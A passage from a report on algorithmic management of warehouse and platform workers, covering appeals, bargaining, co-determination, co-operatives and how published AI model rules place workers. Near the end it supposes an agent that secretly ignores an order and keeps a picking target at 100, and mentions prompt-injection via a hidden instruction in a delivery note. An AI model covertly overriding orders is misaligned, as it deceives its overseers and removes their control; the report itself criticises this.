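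In January 2026, New York City's council passed a law that would let Uber and Lyft remove drivers only for just cause or a genuine economic reason. The companies persuaded a court to block it in July (Stephens, *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections*, 2026), and unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block. Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing over a separate law on removing delivery workers (Lebowitz, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, 2026).

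Uber has a good reason to withhold some evidence, because a driver who learns who complained might find the passenger. But a neutral reviewer could see the full complaint while the driver saw a version without identifying details. The reviewer could then at least check whether the driver had enough information to reply.

### Decisions too small to appeal

Washington drivers can appeal only if they lose access for three or more consecutive days. This limit keeps thousands of trivial cases away from the panel, but a company could block a driver for two days every month and she would have no right to appeal.

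Many of the decisions software makes are far smaller. Suppose an error in a delivery app underpays each of 1,000 couriers by 50p a shift. Over 250 shifts, each loses £125 and the company saves £125,000. An appeal takes 20 minutes, so a courier who can earn £12 an hour would lose £4 in earnings to recover 50p. Nobody appeals, even if the procedure has every feature in the table.

Hsieh's right covers only severe interference, so it would not cover this case either. This is the problem of micro-domination again, and the practical solution is to let people challenge the decisions together. A union could check a sample of the couriers' pay and bring one claim for all of them, or a regulator could order the company to correct every affected payment without waiting for individual claims. In Bologna, unions brought the case against Deliveroo's ranking of couriers; a single courier who lost a few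 shifts would have had trouble finding out why.

A right to contest works for errors because everyone can agree on the correct payment. It does less for a courier who thinks an accurate formula pays too little.

### Workers' own records

A worker who wants to challenge a company usually has to rely on the company's data. In *FareShare*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tried to change this with a tool they designed over six months with Washington's largest union for ride-hailing drivers. With a driver's permission, the tool collects her past trips and earnings and calculates what she lost while her account was deactivated. State law bases compensation on her average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation.

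Union staff used to copy these figures from screenshots into a spreadsheet. Gathering the records took about 25 minutes per case, and writing the report took two to three hours. The tool could cut the gathering to two and a half minutes and the writing to two minutes. The union's lawyers could also use the data to check what a platform told them, which may matter more than the time saved.

In three months, 178 accounts signed up, but data sometimes failed to synchronise, the consent process caused friction, and security warnings from the platforms frightened drivers. A driver who has just lost her account has good reason to be nervous about such a warning. Rao and colleagues also stress that someone has to maintain such a tool and that the union's staff need reasons to keep using it.

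Records like these help workers prove a mistake and bargain with evidence. If the drivers found that a new formula had cut their pay by 8%, they would know what to complain about, but Uber could still keep the formula.

### Bargaining before the software arrives

The main advantage collective bargaining has over appeals is that unions can negotiate the rule itself. A contract could cap a picking target, bar managers from using call length in appraisals or require the employer to suspend a system that harms people. It can also cover the small decisions that no one would appeal individually.

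Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before their employer installs it, so bargaining should cover its design as well as its introduction. They also want employers to remain responsible for software bought from vendors. Under that rule, Amira's employer could not answer her complaint by blaming an update.

Bargaining depends on workers' ability to make refusal costly for the employer. A union with few members may get a meeting but no concessions. Even a strong union needs people who understand the software, and it may accept a harsh target in return for higher pay, which could suit most members but hurt those with bad backs. App drivers in the United States also face a legal obstacle, because competition law can treat contractors who bargain together over pay as a cartel unless a state authorises the bargaining.

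### A right to say no

German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger position. An employer needs the council's agreement to use technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. So the council can stop an employer from acting alone, but the board can overrule the council.

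Such a council at Amira's warehouse could have made its consent conditional on a right to approve later changes to the target formula. The vendor's new default would then have needed the workers' agreement before it took effect, and nobody would have had to win an appeal. At one German telecoms company, the works council's agreements with management required the company to consult before buying new technology and to publish a plan for the next two years of digital changes.

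Co-determination also takes time and expertise. A 2021 law made it easier for works councils to bring in experts on AI, and CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, treats it as a good example of the technical support that worker representatives need. Many smaller German firms have no works council at all. Where a council exists, it can't fix every problem with a job. In one large food-delivery company, the main difficulties for the works council and unions came from the couriers' precarious employment, and researchers found no evidence that the company used its software to profile and discipline individuals.

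Employers worry that sharing decisions will reduce the productivity gains they bought the software for. Milanez (2025) tested this for the OECD in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, using a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design and agreed on a version that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve the workers' jobs.

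Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as showing that consultation preserved the gains while improving job quality. Milanez concludes only that the participants "deem" the design to have these effects. Nobody ran it in a working factory for a year, and Milanez calls for studies with more participants, sectors and countries. The three firms already had works councils, so their managers were used to negotiating, and the workers knew that their representatives had legal rights if talks failed. A British employer that consults staff and then does as it likes might get a different result.

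Even so, the experiment is useful evidence that a redesign can benefit workers without reducing output. It fits the OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which found in surveys of manufacturing and finance that consultation was associated with better outcomes for workers. The surveys can't show how much of that association is due to consultation itself.

### Owning the platform

Workers who own a platform can write its rules themselves. platform.coop's *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies* argues for worker ownership by drawing on the philosopher Langdon Winner, who compared the design of a technology to a constitution. Whoever designs a delivery app decides who gets which job, what it pays and whether couriers can talk to each other. On this view, a union that only reacts to unfair treatment leaves the company to write those rules.

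CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery co-operatives, adapts its app to each local co-operative that joins. Couriers in a hilly town could decide that the software should count climbs as well as distance. Eva, a ride-hailing co-operative founded in Montreal, admitted both passengers and drivers as members. That gives passengers a say in the service, but drivers then share control with people who want cheap rides.

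The usual objection is that competition will force co-operatives to copy their rivals. If customers choose the cheapest service, members may have to vote for low pay and a punishing pace to stay in business, and so exploit themselves. A co-operative can afford better rules than its rival only if it attracts enough passengers. Suppose a conventional app keeps 25% of a £20 fare and pays the driver £15, while a co-operative needs only 15% to run its app and pays £17. If both apps offer two trips an hour, the co-operative's drivers earn £34 an hour, compared with £30 at the conventional app. But if the co-operative is small and its drivers get only one and a half trips an hour, they earn £25.50.

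The platform.coop essay acknowledges this difficulty and calls for laws and supportive institutions that stop rivals from undercutting co-operatives by treating workers badly. It also predicts conflict among members. The sociologist Robert Michels thought democratic organisations tend to produce ruling groups, and a few members who understand the dispatch code could become one. A founding document gave Ben the power to expel his eleven colleagues, but a settings page that only he knows how to use could give him a similar power.

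### Do exit and voice leave something out?

Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, argues that neither leaving nor complaining is enough. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses to a failing organisation "exit" and "voice". Like the labour republicans, Capasso objects that workers who leave may only change masters, because other employers use similar software and follow similar norms. A basic income would make moving easier but would not change who has authority in the next workplace.

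A right to contest is limited partly because workers adapt to the software. Capasso describes job applicants who change foreign-sounding names to satisfy hiring software. A worker who has learned to resemble the software's ideal employee may never complain, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that the system treats workers well. Capasso adds that employers' own assessments of a system's risks can become a formality.

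Capasso's answer is workplace democracy, in which workers help make the rules and know how the systems work before anyone uses them. This is arguably a stronger form of voice, so Capasso's argument is against voice without power. The argument is convincing about appeals, but it is less clear that democracy would reach the norms Capasso describes, since employees who vote on hiring software may prefer applicants who resemble themselves. Capasso also acknowledges that researchers still need to find out how co-determination and other arrangements shape AI in different sectors.

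### Which remedy would satisfy whom?

The people who disagree about what is wrong with an employer's power need different things from a remedy.

| View | The least that would probably satisfy it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom is non-interference | Quick appeals with full back pay | They undo wrongful interference, and unused power was never the problem |
| Lovett: public, reliably enforced rules | A published rule and an independent appeal | The appeal keeps managers to the rule, whoever wrote it |
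| Taylor: competition and exit | Several employers and low moving costs | An employer who abuses its power loses workers |
| Hsieh: contestation | A hearing before major decisions and redress afterwards | Managers keep the final decision but must answer for it |
| Breen and Hirvonen: voice as a right of equal citizens | Co-determination or more | Workers must share control, even if exit would protect them as well |
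| Anderson: no unaccountable superiors | Managers who answer to workers, and a say in how the job is done | The hierarchy of offices can stay if it doesn't make some people inferiors |
| Gourevitch's labour republicans | Worker ownership across much of the economy | One co-operative removes one boss, but people still depend on owners as a class |

It is less clear whether Pettit would think a right to contest is enough. He has relied on workers being able to leave for other jobs in a healthy labour market, and a picker with several good offers might not need a vote on her target. If she has no such offers, his account of citizens as authors and editors suggests that she needs more than a right to appeal. A works council that can delay a new target gives her a share in writing the rule, and a binding appeal protects her when someone misapplies it. She needs both, because her colleagues on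 the council may agree to a target that she can't meet.

Relational egalitarians would ask what the council had agreed to as well as who was on it. If a majority of pickers voted to keep the canteen screen because they enjoyed the competition, the ten people in red would still be insulted, even though they had a say.

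## What would it take to align a managing AI with workers?

Appeals, unions and works councils restrain an employer from outside its software. Engineers could also try to build software that treats workers well. This is an example of what AI researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits it should. Someone has to decide whose goals count. At Amira's warehouse, the software was doing just what her employer wanted by the third month after the update, but she still had her warning.

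### The employer's goals and everyone else's

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether a system achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment concerns its effects on larger groups, including costs that fall on other people (externalities). Engineers can work on direct alignment by making systems more robust. Social alignment usually fails because an individual's goals conflict with a group's, so Korinek and Balwit want governments and others to enforce existing norms on developers and operators, and to design new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

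The rule-based AI manager in the Minecraft experiment, which followed its rules and underpaid the players, is a small example of the difference.

A picker's strain is less obviously an externality, because the textbook victim is a bystander, such as someone who lives downwind of a factory, while a picker has a contract and a wage. Where pickers can easily leave, Taylor could rightly argue that the wage already covers the strain, since a warehouse that demands more must pay more or lose them. Where they can't, the employer gets the extra output and the pickers bear the strain without extra pay, much as the people downwind bear the pollution.

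*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces the alignment problem to a gap between the reward that designers specify and what the relevant people value, including the designer, the user and others affected by the system. It compares the reward to a contract. A contract that covered every contingency would leave no gap, but such contracts become complex and strange, as *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) notes in discussing the comparison. Real contracts leave most things out, and people rely on law and custom to fill in the rest.

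Suppose a warehouse manager tells a new team leader to raise the picking rate. The team leader knows he mustn't lock the toilets to do it, even though his contract doesn't mention them. A formula that maximises scans doesn't include that rule unless an engineer adds it. A language model trained on human writing has learned it, and in that respect would make a better manager.

But a picker's own contract also has a gap, since it usually sets her hours and wage but leaves her pace mostly unspecified. Law and custom mostly let the employer fill that gap by giving orders. So an AI that filled the gaps in its instructions exactly as law and custom do would still let the employer choose the pace. This conclusion is an inference from the comparison, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer only as a guide to designing AI.

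### Whom the published rules put in charge

Many systems that set picking targets are simple formulas, and no AI developer's code of conduct applies to them. But a company can build an agent on a general-purpose language model and have it plan shifts, message pickers and recommend warnings. The agent's behaviour would then depend partly on rules the model's developer has published.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. Claude acts on behalf of its "principals", which are Anthropic, operators and users, and should give weight to their instructions. An operator is a company or individual that accesses the model through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. A user is someone who interacts with the model in that product. Anthropic generally gets the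 most trust and users the least, though the order isn't strict.

OpenAI's rules have a similar structure. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the goal as models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" among the company's aims. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, when instructions conflict, models should put OpenAI's platform rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then the user's.

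Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code comes first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft, and planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027.

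An employer that builds its own managing agent is the operator (in OpenAI's terms, the developer). If it rents the agent from a vendor, the vendor may be the operator and the warehouse's managers may be users. Either way, the workers who take orders from the agent have no rank of their own. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an employee. They want it to treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer", and a user like an adult member of the public.

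### Where a picker fits

Under Anthropic's rules, people's status depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of person or organisation they are. A picker's status therefore depends on how her employer sets up the software. The statuses in this table are inferences from Anthropic's definitions.

| What the agent does | Picker's likely status | What Anthropic asks of the model |
|---|---|---|
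| Chats with her on her scanner | User | Help her within the employer's limits, and never work against her basic interests |
| Analyses her scans and advises a manager | Third party | Consider her wellbeing, but act for the manager |
| Negotiates shifts with her for the employer | Third party | Be honest and considerate, but don't represent her interests |
| Writes a target formula that then runs without it | Third party | Avoid producing harmful code |

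An employer could therefore turn its pickers from users into third parties by removing the chat box. In the last row, Anthropic's rules would apply to Claude while it wrote the formula, but not to the formula once it was running.

A picker's scans and complaints may also reach the agent as data. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as commands. Hennis reports that Microsoft's draft likewise gives files, web pages and the output of other tools no authority by default. This rule is sensible for security, because without it anyone could lower a target by hiding an instruction in a delivery note. It also means that the agent can take a complaint in a spreadsheet into account but doesn't have to do what it asks.

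Third parties get some protection. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". The comparison fits a work target that would injure people, but it fits a merely exhausting one less well, because building codes protect neighbours from physical danger without giving them a say in what is built.

### What an employer may not make the model do

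If the picker is a user, an operator may limit what Claude does for her but may not use Claude against her. Suppose a warehouse manager gives five instructions to the agent on the picker's scanner. The responses below are what Anthropic's text seems to imply, not rulings by Anthropic or test results.

| Instruction | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say the lorry leaves at five when it leaves at six | Refuse | This deceives her and creates false urgency |
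| Call the slowest ten pickers lazy in a group message | Refuse | Operators may not have Claude demean users |
| Ignore anyone who reports chest pain | Refuse, and refer her to emergency services | Her life may be at risk |
| Don't discuss how the target works | Probably comply, but tell her there is something it can't discuss | There may be a business reason, unless the secrecy damages her interests |
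| Raise the target from 90 to 110 | Probably comply | There is an obvious business reason and no clear sign of serious harm |

The refusals would be a gain for workers, because plenty of human managers lie about deadlines and insult people. Republican theorists should also welcome limits that come from outside the firm, because an employer can't remove them by changing its instructions. Relational egalitarians would like the ban on demeaning people.

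The pickers don't control these limits either. Anthropic wrote them, expects to revise them, and warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document. An employer who dislikes the limits can look for a model with weaker ones. Hennis advises companies that buy AI to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of how a model should behave, not as a control. Workers have reason to read all such documents that way.

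Like European law in the Irish warehouse, the rules exclude various kinds of mistreatment and leave the number to the employer.

### Which humans are in control?

According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft requires models never to resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and never to hide records of their actions from human auditors. The company's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). That idea doesn't settle which people matter more when the finance director wants a target of 110 and the pickers want 95.

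By oversight, Anthropic mainly means its own ability to correct Claude through legitimate channels, and its decisions prevail if Claude's principals disagree about safety. It also wants Claude to remain open to correction by operators and users, as far as their roles allow. The people who oversee high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act will also work for the employer. A warehouse picker benefits if somebody can stop a malfunctioning AI agent, but she gains no influence over her target because she isn't the one who can stop it.

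These rules address the serious danger that an AI might escape everyone's control, which is a different problem from an employer's power over staff. Building an agent that secretly takes the workers' side in response would be a mistake. Suppose an agent is ordered to raise the target to 110, judges the order unfair, and quietly keeps the target at 100. The pickers are better off today, but they now depend on the agent's goodwill, which they can't control either.

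So republicans have their own reason to support a choice that *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains: OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Askell and colleagues similarly prefer Claude to raise concerns or decline a task before it takes any drastic step on its own.

Open refusal is different, and Askell and colleagues give a good argument for it. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" such people need, and to refuse to help them. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether its holder gained it through a fair process, is subject to meaningful checks, and uses it openly.

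Anthropic's examples include coups and rigged elections, and it accepts that ordinary economic life involves seeking advantage. Applying the argument to a warehouse goes beyond those examples, but it also holds on this smaller scale. A warehouse needs the cooperation of people like the team leader who deletes a picker's idle time because he saw that the aisle was blocked. An agent that passes on every warning replaces him, and the more obedient it is, the less protection the picker has from the company's decision. This suggests that the agent should tell managers when a warning looks unfair and keep a record that the workers' representatives can read, though it needn't refuse every harsh target.

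### Choosing a target

Three broad designs could go further than a developer's general rules. A company could give its software fixed limits, include workers' welfare in the goal the software pursues, or give workers control over that goal. The following example and its numbers are invented for this report, and they illustrate the designs without testing them.

A warehouse has 200 pickers and a target of 90 items an hour. Raising the target to 100 would bring the employer an extra £8,000 a week, but the workers would together need an extra £4,000 a week in pay to make up for the added strain. Raising it to 110 instead would make both figures £14,000.

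To include welfare in the goal, an engineer gives the workers' costs a weight, w. The software then picks the target with the highest score:

score = employer's gain − w × workers' cost

| Weight w | Score of 90 | Score of 100 | Score of 110 | Software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −2 | −21 | 90 |

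The target of 110 beats 100 when 14 − 14w is greater than 8 − 4w, which is true when w is below 0.6. The target of 100 beats 90 when w is below 2. So the software chooses 110 if w is below 0.6, 100 if w is between 0.6 and 2, and 90 if w is above 2.

This design resembles a common view of alignment, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that an AI aligned with several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Somebody has to choose the weights in any such aggregate. A weight of 1 sounds fair because it counts a pound of strain as much as a pound of profit, and at that weight the software chooses 100.

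Suppose the employer starts with a weight of 0.7 and changes it to 0.5 one evening. The next morning the target is 110, and the workers' costs have risen from £4,000 a week to £14,000. The software still works as designed and still takes their welfare into account. The employer is the kindly master even while the weight is 0.7, because they can reset it overnight.

Fixing the weight wouldn't be enough either. If the employer's consultant estimated the burden of 110 on workers at 8 instead of 14, the software would choose 110 even at a weight of 1, with a score of 6 against 4. The employer could also leave 100 off the list of options or replace the software. Better estimates would require data on workers' pain, health and need for money, which the employer could also use to personalise pay, as in Petra's case.

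### Limits and consent

A fixed limit avoids these problems with measurement. If the software may not set a target above 105, it will choose 100 even when w is 0. Askell and colleagues prefer to cultivate good judgment in Claude for most purposes, but they note that clear rules are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and are harder to manipulate a model into breaking. However, rules don't anticipate every situation. A limit on items per hour wouldn't stop the company from giving pickers heavier items, and the employer could still choose as it liked within the limit. Nor would the limit constrain an employer that could lift it on its own.

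Suppose the target can change only if both the employer and the pickers' representatives agree. Moving it from 90 to 100 brings the employer £8,000, and the pickers need at least £4,000 to accept it, so a bonus of, say, £6,000 leaves both sides better off. Moving it from 100 to 110 would bring the employer another £6,000, but the pickers would need at least another £10,000, so no bonus could satisfy both sides and they settle on 100.

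That is the target the software set at a weight of 1. But here nobody had to choose a weight, the pickers judged the burden on themselves, and they were paid for the extra work. Their consent would also have to cover the formula, the data behind it and any replacement for the software, or the employer could get around the agreement.

Pickers who need money by Friday may consent to work that damages their backs for too small a bonus. Limits can partly correct this weakness of consent. The best arrangement probably combines a safety limit that neither side can bargain away, consent for any change below it, and software that estimates welfare only to advise the people who decide. Including welfare in the AI's goal is the weakest of the three designs on its own, though employers may accept it most readily because they give up nothing.

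### Employers and customers

An employer could object that it owns the business, bears the losses and has to explain late orders to customers. This is a good argument against letting the pickers set the target alone, because by insisting on 90 they would block a change worth £8,000 to the employer that costs them only half as much. It is a weaker argument against requiring both sides to agree, because the employer would still decide what to sell, where to build and what to charge, and the pace of work affects the pickers' bodies, which the employer doesn't own. The two sides could agree in advance on temporary increases for busy weeks, and a neutral chair could settle a deadlock, as in German firms with works councils.

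Customers also have a stake in the target. Suppose faster picking is worth £3,000 a week to them at 100 and £5,000 at 110. If the software adds these benefits to the employer's, it will choose 110 over 100 whenever w is below 0.8, up from 0.6. With w at 0.7, the target would rise to 110 without any change in w. Whoever decides whose interests the software includes therefore has some of the same power as whoever sets w. Under joint consent, the result wouldn't change even if customers paid the full value of their benefit, because moving from 100 to 110 would bring in an extra £8,000 but cost the pickers £10,000.

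Patients waiting to speak to an advice nurse have a much stronger claim than shoppers waiting for a parcel, though more staff would also shorten the patients' wait.

### Conflicts among workers

Workers don't all want the same thing, even within one warehouse. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, argues that AI can hardly align with humans in general when humans aren't aligned with each other at any level above the individual.

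Suppose 180 of the pickers would each find a target of 100 only slightly harder, at a cost of £10 a week, while 20 with bad backs would each bear a cost of £110. The total is still £4,000, and software that uses only the total would treat this the same as a cost of £20 for everyone. Voting doesn't solve the problem. A bonus of £6,000 comes to £30 each, so 180 people gain £20, 20 people lose £80, and the proposal wins by 180 votes to 20.

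A better agreement would let the 20 keep the old target and go without the bonus. If every picker contributes equally to the employer's gain, the employer gains £7,200 instead of £8,000. After it pays £5,400 in bonuses, it is still £1,800 ahead, and nobody is worse off than before. The agreement should also keep the list of exempt pickers private, because a public list would be a new way to mark people as inferior.

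### Who speaks for the pickers?

An elected council or a union can say yes or no on the pickers' behalf, but a model that predicts their answers cannot. Even if it correctly predicts that most of them would accept 100 for a bonus of £6,000, they haven't agreed to anything, and they can't vote the model out as they could their representatives. Predictions and surveys can still help representatives notice people they tend to overlook, such as agency workers who may not have a vote.

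Workers could also have their own agent. Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules don't require operators to be employers, so a union could deploy a model and instruct it to check the company's targets. The pickers would then be the model's users, and the union would be its operator, as their employer is in the warehouse's system. In a negotiation, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest with the other side while acting only for its principals, which is roughly what members expect of a union official. Alternatively, the employer and the works council could jointly operate one managing agent, with settings that change only when both approve.

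Neither arrangement requires an AI developer to rewrite its rules. But a union's agent can check only the numbers it has, so the employer would have to share its scan records, its estimates of workers' costs and a log of every change to the formula.
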